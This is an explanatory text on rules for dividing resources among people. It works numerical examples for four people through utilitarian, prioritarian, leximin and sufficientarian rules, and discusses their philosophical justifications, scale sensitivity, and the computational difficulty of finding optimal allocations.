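At γ = 1 the process works like pouring water into connected containers whose floors are at different heights. Each person's floor is their starting welfare divided by their gain per unit, which is 4 for Ana, 4.5 for Cho, 6 for Ben and about 6.7 for Dee. The first half unit goes to Ana and brings her level with Cho. Ana and Cho then share units equally until they reach Ben's floor, and the three share equally until they reach Dee's. All four split the remaining 6.5 units equally, which raises the water to about 8.3. Each person's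 share is the depth of water above their floor, or 4.3 units for Ana, 2.3 for Ben, 3.8 for Cho and 1.6 for Dee.

| γ | Units to Ana, Ben, Cho, Dee | Final welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 12 | (2, 6, 9, 56) | 73 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 4.8, 7.2 | (2, 6, 18.5, 41.7) | 68.2 |
| 1 | 4.3, 2.3, 3.8, 1.6 | (4.1, 8.3, 16.6, 24.9) | 53.9 |
| 2 | 8.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0 | (6.0, 8.5, 12.0, 20) | 46.5 |

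Ana gets nothing until γ passes about 0.6, so a prioritarian system may give the worst-off person none of the supply. At γ = 2 she gets two thirds of it, and total welfare is 26.5 lower than under the utilitarian rule.

Maximising this score exactly is less dangerous than maximising the utilitarian sum. When Dee's estimated gain fell from 3 to 1.99, the utilitarian rule moved all 12 units to Cho. At γ = 1, the same error moves only 1.6 units from Dee to the other three. Nozick's utility monster is also much less of a problem. Even if Dee gained 3,000 per unit, the rule with γ = 1 would give Dee 6.6 units and the others the rest. If γ is above 1, raising Dee's gain per unit eventually reduces Dee's share, because a tiny amount already makes Dee so well off that further gains hardly count. If γ is below 1, a large enough gain per unit still gets Dee almost everything.

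Units that can't be divided are easy to allocate if they are identical. The system hands them out one at a time, each to the person whose g(w) would rise most. At γ = 1, Ana gets 4 units, Ben 2, Cho 4 and Dee 2.

Indivisible goods that differ from one another are much harder to allocate. Under the utilitarian rule, each good can go to whoever values it most, regardless of the others. Under a prioritarian rule, a good counts for less when it goes to someone who has already received something, so each decision depends on the rest. If two people have equal welfare and there are five goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 to either of them, any concave curve favours the even split, with 8 and 7 for one person and 6, 5 and 4 for the other. A program that hands out the goods from largest to smallest, always to whoever is behind, ends up with 17 and 13. With 40 goods there are over a trillion ways to divide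 them between two people, and no known method finds the best split quickly in every case. Approximate methods often come close enough to the best score, but the result may still not be good enough for a person who gets 13 instead of 15.

### Moving the zero

Adding 10 to everyone's starting welfare score changes nobody's life, gain per unit or rank. But at γ = 1 the floors become 24 for Ana, 16 for Ben, 9.5 for Cho and 10 for Dee, and the water stops at 15.75. Ana, who previously had the largest share, now gets nothing because her floor is above the water level.

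| Rule | Units on the original scale | Units after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 4.3, 2.3, 3.8, 1.6 | 0, 0, 6.25, 5.75 |
| γ = 2 | 8.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 3.3, 3.3, 4.2, 1.2 |
| Kolm-Pollak, λ = 10 | 3.0, 4.4, 4.2, 0.5 | 3.0, 4.4, 4.2, 0.5 |

Dee is ten times as well off as Ana on the original scale but only 2.5 times as well off on the new one, so an Atkinson rule treats the two as much closer together. Such a change of scale could easily happen by accident if one team scores the worst possible life as 0 and another gives that score to a life barely worth living. An Atkinson rule with γ of 1 or more also fails at zero, where the weight becomes infinite, and the formulas give no sensible answer for negative welfare.

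A Kolm-Pollak rule has the same problem when the unit changes, so in either family a curve is valid only for the scale it was chosen for. *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?* (Sakamoto 2021) gives the example of a planner who chose a curve for incomes in dollars and can use it on incomes in yen only after converting them to dollars. A system should therefore store the zero and the unit with γ, and reject welfare numbers that come without a zero and a unit.

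Asking people about leaky transfers reduces the problem, because the γ estimated from their answers changes with the scale and offsets part of the shift. The person who wanted at least a third to arrive had a γ of 0.48 on the original scale. With 10 added to both levels, the same answer gives a γ of about 1.2. Ana gets none of the 12 units on either scale when it is used with its own γ. Errors can arise when γ comes from one scale and the welfare numbers from another. Answers about several pairs of people would also show whether a single γ fits them all with the chosen zero.

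### Who chooses γ

Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, leave the choice of curve to the prioritarian's judgement and count this flexibility as an advantage. The flexibility is also a burden for someone building an allocator, because Ana's share in the table above ranges from nothing to two thirds of the supply, and every row with γ above zero is prioritarian.

Surveys give very different values. In England, the health economist Matthew Robson and colleagues found in 2017 that the public's median answers about health inequality implied a γ of about 11. Healthy life expectancy differs by only about a fifth between the richest and poorest fifths of the country, so a γ of 11 weights gains to the poorest about seven times as heavily as gains to the richest. Applied to Ana at 2 and Dee at 20, the same γ would weight Ana's gains a hundred billion times as heavily as Dee's, so an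 estimate from one range of welfare is a poor guide to another. People's answers may also mix concern for the worse off with caution about where they would end up themselves, as in the life-satisfaction experiment.

Governments have published weights too, though for money. The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, used an exponent of 1.3 on income. A pound to someone on half the median income then counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound to someone on the median. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the US government's guide to regulatory analysis, allowed agencies to weight income in the same way, with an exponent of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to go back to the 2003 version, which has no such weights.

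These exponents correct for the fact that a pound does a poorer person more good, which a utilitarian would also want. They differ from a prioritarian γ, which puts a further weight on the welfare that the pound produces. Adler and Norheim wrote in 2022 that prioritarianism had not yet influenced government practice, although economists had used its formula since the 1970s.

Perhaps γ should vary with circumstances. Hospitals normally treat the sickest first, but their rules for emergencies favour the patients most likely to survive. New York's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic made saving the most lives the primary goal. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) build a rule that becomes more utilitarian as society's overall welfare falls.

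A simple switch between two rules can lead to a contradiction. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 20% and 40%, and the only ventilator would multiply either patient's chance by 1.5. The planner uses the utilitarian rule in a crisis, defined as overall welfare below 35% as measured by the rule in use, and maximin otherwise. If the planner uses the utilitarian rule, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and average survival is 40%, so there is no crisis and the planner should have used maximin. If it uses maximin, the weaker patient gets the ventilator and the lowest chance is 30%, so there is a crisis and it should have used the utilitarian rule.

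Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the welfare level that sets the rule to equal the level the rule then produces. In their simplest version, with welfare between 0 and 1, an outcome scores

average / (1 + average − lowest)

With survival chances of 10% and 20%, this rule gives the ventilator to the stronger patient, by 0.182 to 0.171. With chances of 30% and 60%, the ventilator goes to the weaker one, by 0.488 to 0.462. An Atkinson rule couldn't switch like this, because tripling everyone's number doesn't change its ranking. A Kolm-Pollak rule could, because it gives less priority to the worse off as the gaps between people shrink.

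The proposal gives up separability, though, so people the decision doesn't affect can change its outcome. If a third person, whose survival chance is 90% whatever happens, is added to the first case, the ventilator now goes to the weaker patient, by 0.329 to 0.325, because the healthy bystander makes the group look less like one in crisis. Whoever decides which people belong to the group can therefore decide who gets treated. There is also no agreement on whether priority for the worst off should rise or fall as welfare falls. Echenique and colleagues also describe the opposite rule, which gives the worst off more priority as welfare falls, and cite governments that responded to crises by shifting education money towards vulnerable pupils.

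### One person's gamble and two people's conflict

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised an objection in 2009 that does not depend on the size of γ. In their example, Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment, and she must be treated before anyone knows which. Treatment for the severe impairment would give her a welfare of 4 if she develops that one and 7 if she develops the slight one. Treatment for the slight impairment would give her 2 or 10 instead. Her expected welfare is higher with the second treatment, 6 against 5.5, so it is better for her on the usual assumption that people should be neutral about risk in their own welfare. A prioritarian who averages √w over the two possibilities chooses the first, by 2.32 to 2.29. Nobody else is affected, so it is hard to see on whose behalf the planner is overruling her interests.

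Suppose that Bernard will certainly have the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and only one of them can be treated. Treating Bernard gives (4, 7) and treating Chimwala gives (2, 10). These are the same numbers as in Anandi's case, so the prioritarian sum ranks the treatments the same way. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that the cases are morally different. Bernard can complain that he is the worse off of two people with competing claims, whereas Anandi is the only person affected and can weigh her own risks.

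Some prioritarians reply that their rule is only for settling conflicts between people, so Anandi should have the treatment that is better for her. This is easy to program, but it is awkward that her treatment would change if it also made some tiny difference to a neighbour, because the case would then involve two people. In *Another defence of the priority view*, Parfit (2012) answered with a mixed principle that gives weight both to people's expected welfare and to how they actually end up.

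Others accept the verdict about Anandi. Nils Holtug asks us to imagine a child who may turn out badly off or well off and will enjoy some benefit either way. It seems natural to say that the benefit would matter more if the child's life goes badly, even though only one child is involved. This shows that the prioritarian weighting makes sense for a single person, but not that the planner may impose it against that person's own interest.

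Prioritarians can answer the charge that they ignore competing claims with Adler's account, in which Bernard's claim is stronger because his smaller benefit comes at a lower level of welfare. The objection weakens further if one drops the assumption of risk neutrality. If it is prudent to be exactly as cautious as the prioritarian curve implies, then the first treatment is better for Anandi too and the conflict disappears. But a designer who relies on this agreement must set γ to match the right attitude to risk in one's own life, and can't choose it by asking about leaky transfers.

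## Leximin: the worst-off first, then the next

As γ rises, an Atkinson rule approaches leximin, which gives priority to the worst-off person however much everyone else loses. In the four-person example, leximin gives Ana the first 8 units, which raise her from 2 to Ben's level of 6. Raising both of them by 1 then takes 3 units, two for Ana and one for Ben, so the remaining 4 units bring them to about 7.3. Ana receives 10.7 units in total, Ben 1.3 and the others none. Final welfare is (7.3, 7.3, 9, 20), which sums to 43.7, compared with 73 under the utilitarian rule.

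### Maximin and Rawls's difference principle

Maximin picks the same allocation here, because raising the lowest welfare uses up every unit. The two rules differ when the worst-off person can't use the whole supply. Suppose Ana can use only 4 units, so her welfare stops at 4. Maximin ranks all allocations that give her those 4 units as equally good, even one that throws the other 8 away. Leximin goes on to the next worst-off person and gives 6.3 units to Ben and 1.7 to Cho, for a final welfare of (4, 12.3, 12.3, 20).

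John Rawls made priority for the worst-off famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but his difference principle is not leximin. It allows inequalities only if they improve the position of the least well-off, and it measures that position in social primary goods. Rawls's list of these, as quoted by d'Aspremont (1985) in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, is "rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth". In his theory, liberty comes before the other goods, so no amount of income makes up for losing it. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, points out that Rawls meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for separate decisions about who gets what. The principles describe an ideally just society and give no way to rank two unjust ones, while leximin ranks any two outcomes.

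People often use Rawls's argument for the principle to defend maximin and leximin. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be, and claimed that they would choose to make the worst position as good as possible. Arrow notes that the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi had already used the same thought experiment to defend the utilitarian rule. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone would want the highest average utility, which for a fixed population means the highest sum.

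Rawls disagreed with Vickrey and Harsanyi for two reasons. He thought that extreme caution is reasonable when a whole life is at stake, and that the probabilities are too poorly defined to use. Arrow answers that the utilities in Vickrey's and Harsanyi's arguments already reflect how cautious people are, so adding more caution counts it twice. He says that whether every uncertainty can have a probability is an old and unresolved dispute.

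Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, turns the disagreement into a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then decides who the designer will be in it. An opponent who can choose freely picks the worst position, so the designer should maximise the lowest welfare. If the opponent must instead give the designer an equal chance of every position, the designer should maximise the average. The argument for maximin therefore needs people behind the veil to plan as if an enemy were choosing their place, and ignorance alone does not seem to justify that.

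### How Hammond equity leads to absolute priority

The earlier derivation of leximin starts from a planner who can compare people's levels of welfare but not their gains. Hammond's derivation starts from a value judgement, Hammond equity, under which any gain to a worse-off person outweighs any loss to someone who still ends up better off than them. It also needs anonymity, strong Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

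That axiom covers only conflicts between two people, but a chain of such conflicts extends it to everyone. Suppose four people have welfare (4, 20, 20, 20). Applying the axiom to the first person and each of the others in turn gives the following lists, each ranking at least as high as the one before:

- (4.1, 5.5, 20, 20)
- (4.2, 5.5, 5.5, 20)
- (4.3, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5)

Everyone is better off in (5, 6, 6, 6) than in the last of these, so strong Pareto ranks it higher. By transitivity, it also ranks above (4, 20, 20, 20), although the worst-off person gains 1 and the other three lose 42 in total. The gain at each step can be as small as we like, so a chain of a million steps lets one person's gain of 0.001 outweigh large losses to a million others.

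Because of anonymity, the planner can sort the lists beforehand. If the lowest few numbers in two lists match, the same steps apply to the first position where the lists differ, and the people below it stay as they are. This covers every case that leximin decides.

d’Aspremont and Gevers, who credit the argument to Hammond, stress that it uses neither separability nor any limit on what the planner knows. A planner who could measure everyone's gains perfectly would still have to follow leximin after accepting the axiom. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, gives a more general result. Under independence, and if people's welfare can take any values, a society that settles every conflict between two people by leximin must settle every larger conflict the same way.

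Much of the axiom's appeal comes from picturing two people, one of them badly off. Someone who finds (4.1, 5) fairer than (4, 10) may not realize that accepting this in every case also settles conflicts between one person and a million. The Pigou-Dalton principle doesn't have this consequence, because it applies only when the worse-off person gains as much as the better-off person loses. Cousins explains the difference in terms of leaks. Under the stronger axiom, some transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement however little of it arrives, as long as some does.

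### Computing it for divisible goods

When a resource is divisible, a program can find the leximin allocation in rounds.

1. Find the highest level of welfare that everyone can reach at the same time.
2. Find the people who can't rise above that level without pushing someone else below it, and fix their welfare there.
3. Repeat for everyone else, keeping the fixed levels, until nobody is left.

When Ana can use only 4 units, the first round fixes her at a level of 4, the second fixes Ben and Cho at 12.3, and the third fixes Dee at 20. Every round fixes at least one person, so there are never more rounds than people. With constant gains, each round is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even when it is very large.

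If nobody's gain depends on what others receive, the first round is even simpler. The system picks a level, adds up the units needed to raise everyone below it to that level, and adjusts the level until the total matches the supply. As with the utilitarian cutoff, many machines can share this work by exchanging one number at a time.

Errors in an early round carry over to later ones. If a solver stops at 7 instead of 7.33 in the original example, the program fixes Ana and Ben at 7, and the next round gives the leftover unit to Cho, who rises from 9 to 11. *Leximin Approximation* (2023) shows that if the solver always reaches at least a share α of the best value, the result is still approximately leximin, with a factor of α² / (1 − α + α²). That factor is about 89% for a solver that reaches 90% of the best value and 33% for one that reaches 50%.

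### Goods that cannot be split

Identical whole units are still easy to allocate. The system gives each unit to whoever is worst off at that point and breaks ties in favour of the person who gains more. Ana gets 10 units and Ben gets 2, for a final welfare of (7, 8, 9, 20).

Leximin is much harder to compute when the goods are indivisible and differ from one another. Computer scientists call the task of making the worst-off person's bundle as valuable as possible the Santa Claus problem, picturing the goods as presents and the people as children. Leximin is at least as hard, since its best allocation also solves this problem. Ivona Bezáková and Varsha Dani proved in 2005 that approximating the best result within any constant factor smaller than 2 is NP-hard, even if values are additive. For example, if the best allocation would give the worst-off child presents worth 10, no fast program can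 guarantee that child presents worth 6 in every case, unless fast exact methods exist for a huge class of problems that most experts think have none.

The known methods are far from that limit. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast randomised method whose worst-case factor grows with the square root of the number of people, regardless of the number of goods. An older method by Deeparnab Chakrabarty, Julia Chuzhoy and Sanjeev Khanna has a factor of about m^ε for m goods. The designer can make ε as small as desired, but the running time grows roughly as m^(1/ε). With 1,000 goods and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 2, but the method takes on the order of 10³⁰ steps, ignoring constants.

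Researchers have made more progress on a special case in which each good has a fixed value but some people have no use for it. Their main tool is the configuration LP, a linear program that allows people to receive fractions of bundles. The highest minimum it finds is never below the true best, which is the highest minimum possible with whole bundles, and researchers try to bound the ratio between the two. Cheng and Mao (2019), in *Restricted Max-Min Allocation*, gave a fast algorithm that comes within a factor of just over 4 of the true best. Boehmer and Huang (2026), in *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus*, prove that the program's answer is at most 3.4 times the true best, improving on the previous bound of 3.534. Their proof doesn't show how to find an allocation that good. A system can therefore estimate the best possible minimum to within a smaller factor than it can guarantee in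 an actual allocation.

The guarantees are better if no single good is worth much to anyone. According to *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025), Bezáková and Dani also showed that with additive values everyone can get at least the best achievable minimum, minus the value of one good. If the best minimum is 100 and no good is worth more than 5 to anyone, everyone can get at least 95. If each good is worth the same to everyone, fast methods can come as close to the best minimum as the designer likes.

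These are worst cases, and real problems are often easier. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) combines leximin with the sum of welfare and solves healthcare and disaster-shelter problems of realistic size in 18 seconds or less per setting. With four people and 12 goods, a computer can check every allocation. But a system that relies on a guarantee of coming within a factor of 4 of the best result may leave the worst-off person, whom leximin puts first, with 2 when 8 was possible.

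### Why leximin has no single score

Most learning systems are trained to raise a single score. No continuous score can represent leximin, because leximin violates the continuity axiom, which any ranking by a continuous score satisfies.

If welfare can be any real number, even a discontinuous function can't represent leximin. Suppose a function gave every pair of welfare levels a score in leximin's order. For each level w, (w, w + 2) would score higher than (w, w + 1), so there would be a fraction between the two scores. For any higher level v, (v, v + 1) would score higher than (w, w + 2), so the gaps for different levels would never overlap and each level would have its own fraction. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such function exists.

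A computer stores welfare figures in discrete steps, and on such a grid a single score can rank outcomes exactly as leximin does. If the step is δ and there are n people, the sum of −e^(−kw) over everyone, where w is a person's welfare, is such a score whenever k exceeds ln(n)/δ. To see why, sort the welfare figures of two outcomes from lowest to highest and cancel the positions at the bottom where they agree. At the first difference, the better list is higher by at least δ, and every later figure in that list is at least as high as the one at that position. The remaining e^(−kw) terms in the better list therefore add up to at most n × e^(−kδ) times the worse list's term at that position. When k is above ln(n)/δ, this total is less than that single term, so the better list has the higher score.

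This is the Kolm-Pollak rule with λ = 1/k, and k has to be large. With a million people and welfare steps of 0.01, k must be about 1,400. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds e^(−x) to zero when x is above about 745, so anyone with welfare above about 0.54 would score zero, including Ana, Ben, Cho and Dee whatever they received.

A programmer can avoid this by subtracting the lowest welfare figure from everyone's. The worst-off person's term is then 1, but the computer keeps only about 16 digits, so the score counts only people within about 0.027 of that person. This makes it nearly the same as maximin.

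Sorting people's welfare levels and giving the lowest the largest weight causes the same problem. Chen and Hooker report that the weights needed for leximin vary so much in size that the calculation becomes numerically unstable. If welfare runs from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.01, each weight must be about 2,000 times the next. With five people, ordinary computer arithmetic can then miss a one-step change in the best-off person's welfare.

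A designer who trains a system on a single score must therefore give up part of leximin. A smaller k gives a steep prioritarian rule, under which a large enough loss to better-off people outweighs a small gain to the worst-off. Using the minimum itself keeps absolute priority for the worst-off, and Cousins shows that standard methods can train a model this way. The training alternates between improving the model and shifting weight onto the groups it serves worst. But once the worst-off group can't improve, the objective doesn't reward helping anyone else.

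Leximin is easier to run outside the learned part of the system. A model can estimate how much each person would gain, and an ordinary program can then apply the rule in rounds, starting with the worst-off. If the program only has to choose from a list of options, it doesn't need to give each one a score. It can sort each option's outcomes from worst-off to best-off and compare the sorted lists directly.

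### Arrow's objection

Suppose each unit raises Ana's welfare by 0.01 instead of 0.5. She would need 400 units to catch up with Ben, so leximin gives her all 12. Her welfare rises by 0.12, to 2.12, while the same units could have raised Dee's by 36. An Atkinson rule would give Ana any units only if γ were above about 2.4.

Arrow made this objection to Rawls in 1973. He argued that maximin seems to require medical procedures that keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if they cost so much that everyone else becomes poor. In the example, suppose the system can also take back what people already have, and each unit taken from a person hurts them as much as a unit given helps them. It would then move resources to Ana until everyone was at 2.25, which would raise her by 0.25 and lower the other three from 6, 9 and 20.

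A tiny change in Ana's gain per unit can also change the whole allocation. If the units do nothing for her, leximin gives 9 to Ben and 3 to Cho, for a final welfare of (2, 15, 15, 20). If each unit gives her 0.01, or even a millionth, she gets all 12. The outcome therefore depends on whether the worst-off person's measured gain is real.

Rawls considered such cases in *A Theory of Justice* and dismissed them because he thought they would not arise in practice. He assumed that societies are "close-knit", meaning that raising the prospects of the better-off keeps improving the position of the worst-off, for instance because higher rewards encourage training and better work. Arrow thought this was clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. If it were true, he argued, everyone's welfare would rise together and maximin would recommend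 the same policies as maximizing total welfare. When a system divides a fixed supply, close-knittedness fails almost by definition, because giving a unit to Ana leaves one fewer for Ben.

Rawls meant his principle for institutions. That may protect his own theory, but it doesn't protect leximin when a system uses it to divide 12 units, because the system is choosing a single allocation.

Rawls's measure of people's position offers a better defence. If the 12 units are primary goods, such as income, the principle depends on how many units each person holds, not how much welfare they get from them. A unit then counts the same for everyone, so nobody can absorb the whole supply for almost no improvement. The drawback is that the principle does not adjust for how much more some people need, such as the person in Sen's example whose disability halves the welfare that any income brings.

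### Putting a limit on the price

Chen and Hooker want a rule that gives priority to the people in greatest need, "but not at unlimited cost". Their example is a power failure after a disaster. Repairing city lines first restores power to more households per day, but it may leave rural areas in the dark for a very long time.

They build on a rule that Hooker and H. Paul Williams proposed in 2012, which uses a fixed amount of welfare, Δ. With two people, the rule maximises the sum if the gap between them is at least Δ, and the lower welfare if the gap is smaller. For n people, the score is

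(n − 1)Δ + the sum over everyone of max(lowest, w − Δ)

where "lowest" is the welfare of the worst-off person. Anyone within Δ of the lowest counts as if they were at the lowest, and a gain to anyone further up counts at its full value. At Δ = 0 this is the utilitarian rule, and if Δ is large enough it is maximin.

With Δ = 40, the rule gives the answer that most critics of leximin would want.

| Ana's gain per unit | Score of the leximin allocation | Score of giving Dee everything | Choice |
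|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 149.3 | 142 | 10.7 units to Ana, 1.3 to Ben |
| 0.01 | 128.5 | 142 | 12 units to Dee |

When Δ is in the right range, the rule gives priority to the worst-off unless the resource hardly helps them. If Δ is below about 32.7, Dee gets everything even when Ana gains 0.5 per unit, and if it is above about 53.5, Ana gets everything even when she gains only 0.01. Chen and Hooker see it as an advantage that Δ sets how close to the bottom someone must be to count as disadvantaged. In this example, though, the rule protects Ana only if Δ is so large that Dee, at 20, also counts as disadvantaged.

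Chen and Hooker also criticise the original rule for ignoring the welfare of everyone near the bottom except the worst-off. With Δ = 40, (7.3, 7.3, 9, 20) scores the same as (7.3, 7.3, 7.3, 7.3), although Cho and Dee are better off in the first. With three or more people, the rule can also violate the Pigou-Dalton principle. If Δ = 3, moving one unit of welfare from the best-off person to the middle person turns (0, 1, 5) into (0, 2, 4) and lowers the score from 8 to 7.

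Their own version maximises a series of scores. The first is the original one and sets the lowest welfare. Each later score sets the next lowest and gives it extra weight. When the next person is more than Δ above the bottom, the process stops and the rule maximises the sum for everyone who remains. This takes account of everyone near the bottom and satisfies a weaker version of Pigou-Dalton, in which the transfer takes equal amounts from everyone above one level and gives equal amounts to everyone below another. In the four-person example with Δ = 40, it also chooses the leximin allocation when Ana gains 0.5 per unit. When she gains 0.01, it gives 9 units to Ben and 3 to Cho, for final welfare of (2, 15, 15, 20), whereas the original rule gives Dee everything. The first score leaves Ana at 2 because of what Dee could gain, but the later scores give the units to Ben and Cho.

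Both versions require comparing gains as well as levels, so a planner who knows only who is worse off than whom can't use them. They also still produce sudden changes. With Δ = 40, both switch when Ana's gain per unit is about 0.29. Just above that figure she gets all 12 units and ends up at 5.5, and just below it she gets none and stays at 2.

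## The sufficientarian rule: bringing people up to a threshold

Leximin gives priority to whoever is lowest, however well off that person is. If Ana were at 50 and everyone else were higher, she would still come first. Sufficientarians think this priority should end once people have enough.

### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt started the modern debate in 1987 with an attack on economic equality. He argued that poverty is bad because poor people have too little, not because of the gap between them and the rich. If everyone had enough, it would be "of no moral consequence" that some had more. Chung (2016) explains in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* that having enough, for Frankfurt, means being reasonably content, and that what this takes may differ from person to person. A system that followed him would need a separate threshold for each person. If Ana were reasonably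 content at 2 and Dee not until 30, only Dee would have a claim on the 12 units.

Governments often consider whether people have enough, and they usually set the same threshold for everyone. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) gives the example of two-tier health systems, which guarantee everyone basic care and leave further treatment to private insurance.

In 2007 the philosopher Paula Casal split Frankfurt's view into two claims. The positive thesis is that it matters whether people are above the threshold. The negative thesis is that equality and priority for the worse off no longer matter above it. Egalitarians and prioritarians can accept the first, so most of the debate is about the second. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* quotes Casal's objection that Frankfurt's case against inequality does not show that extra resources may go to anyone once everybody has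 enough. His examples are of people harmed by having too little, so they don't apply to a society where everyone has enough.

Sufficientarians can drop the negative thesis by adopting a third claim, which Liam Shields calls the shift thesis. Our reasons for benefiting people change once they reach the threshold, on this view, but do not necessarily vanish. Timmer (2021) notes that definitions of sufficientarianism usually combine two of the three claims.

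Roger Crisp defended a threshold in 2003 with a case about giving fine wine either to ten rich people whose welfare is 80 or to 10,000 even richer people whose welfare is 90. Prioritarians must give extra weight to the ten because they are worse off, but Crisp saw no reason to do so. He argued that an impartial and compassionate observer would feel compassion only for people who are badly off.

Crisp's principle gives absolute priority to gains below the threshold, unless they are trivial. Among people below it, gains matter more the larger they are, the more people receive them and the worse off those people are. Above the threshold, nobody has priority. Crisp accepted the harsh consequence that, with a threshold of 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 comes before raising a whole group from 26 to 100. He also thought the threshold must be higher than basic needs, since we feel compassion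 for the poorest people in a very wealthy society even if their basic needs are met.

### Turning the threshold into a score

The headcount and the shortfall were already standard poverty statistics. In 1984 the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke put them into one family. For each person below the line t, take

((t − w) / t)^p

and average over the whole population, counting zero for everyone at or above the line. At p = 0 this is the share of people who are poor. At p = 1 it is the average shortfall as a fraction of the line. At p = 2 the shortfalls are squared, so one person who is 8 below the line counts as much as 64 people who are 1 below it.

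The three rules give different rankings when a transfer lowers Ana's welfare from 2 to 1 and raises Cho's from 9 to 10. The headcount rule ranks the result higher, because one more person has enough. The shortfall rule ranks the two outcomes equally. The squared-shortfall rule ranks the result lower, because the sum of squared shortfalls rises from 64 + 1 to 81. The transfer is also a change for the worse under the Pigou-Dalton principle. The headcount rule would still rank the result higher if Cho had started at 9.99 and Ana had lost everything.

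Like the headcount and the plain shortfall, the squared version violates Pareto. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, avoid this with a two-stage rule. First, each person below the line adds a fixed penalty to the score, plus an amount that grows at an increasing rate the further below the line they are. The outcome with the smallest total ranks highest. If the totals are equal, the second stage ranks outcomes by the summed welfare of people at or above the line, either as it stands or after a concave transformation. If welfare is summed as it stands, the rule is close to Crisp's principle. As the fixed penalty grows, the first stage approaches the headcount.

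| | Headcount | Shortfall | Squared shortfall | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | no | no | no | yes |
| Continuity | no | yes | yes | no |
| Pigou-Dalton transfer, both people below the line | tie | tie | better | better |
| Pigou-Dalton transfer that drops the giver below the line | worse | tie or better | better | can be worse if there is a fixed penalty |
| Pigou-Dalton transfer, both people above the line | tie | tie | tie | tie or better |

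The two-stage rule satisfies strong Pareto but gives up continuity. It ranks (10, 10) above (9.999, 100), but if the first person in the second outcome gains 0.001, that outcome ranks higher. Cato and Chung, in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, connect continuity with Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike. Many sufficientarian rules besides the headcount are open to the same objection. Alcantud and colleagues reply that a threshold is meant to mark a break. That is plausible if the threshold separates survival from death, but much less so if it separates 9.999 from 10 on a scale of life satisfaction.

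Bossert and colleagues built their rule to also compare populations of different sizes. This requires a critical level, the welfare at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. They prove that the critical level can't be below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the critical level is 8. By strong Pareto, adding someone at 9 is then an improvement. Because this improvement is below the threshold, it has absolute priority over anything above the threshold. Adding a person at 9 would therefore be better than adding the same person at 12, which contradicts strong Pareto.

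### What a believer in the headcount must accept

Alcantud and colleagues measure well-being from 0 to 1 and show that the headcount follows from four axioms. Two familiar ones are separability and the requirement that raising people's well-being never makes an outcome worse. Under a third, there is some level such that having everyone at it is better than any outcome in which one person is below it and all the others share a common level, however high.

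The remaining axiom, which is the most important, applies when one outcome ranks above another. If one person's welfare rises to the top of the scale in the better outcome and changes to any level in the other, while everyone else's welfare stays the same, the better outcome must still rank at least as high as the other. The utilitarian rule violates this axiom. It ranks (0.8, 0.2) above (0.3, 0.5), because the totals are 1.0 and 0.8. If the first person's welfare becomes 1 in the first outcome and 0.9 in the second, the totals become 1.2 and 1.4, and the ranking reverses. The axiom forbids this reversal, even though choosing the first outcome over the second would now give the first person only 0.1 more and the second person 0.3 less.

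Anonymity isn't one of the four axioms because it follows from them. Alcantud and colleagues stress that both critics and supporters can use their proof, since anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable must reject the headcount.

### Finding the best allocation

With one divisible resource, the headcount is easy to maximise. The system works out how many units each person needs to reach the line and starts with whoever needs the fewest. No other group of the same size could reach the line with fewer units. Cho needs 0.5 units, Ben 4 and Ana 16, so the system lifts Cho and Ben with 4.5 units. Ana needs more than the entire supply and Dee already has enough, so the remaining 7.5 units can't change the headcount.

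Under the shortfall rule, the system gives units to whoever gains most from them until that person reaches the line. Cho and Ben again come first, but the remaining 7.5 units now go to Ana, because every gain below the line counts.

| Rule | Units to Ana, Ben, Cho, Dee | Final welfare | People with enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0, 4, 0.5, 0 (7.5 left over) | (2, 10, 10, 20) | 3 |
| Shortfall | 7.5, 4, 0.5, 0 | (5.75, 10, 10, 20) | 3 |
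| Squared shortfall | 9.5, 2.4, 0.1, 0 | (6.8, 8.4, 9.2, 20) | 1 |

Squaring the shortfalls helps Ana most, and nobody new reaches the line. If we add Bossert and colleagues' fixed penalty k for each person below the line to the sum of squared shortfalls, the result moves between the last two rows as k changes. Nobody crosses the line when k is below about 0.7, and only Cho crosses when k is between 0.7 and 3.6. Above 3.6, Ben and Cho both cross, which gives the same allocation as the shortfall rule.

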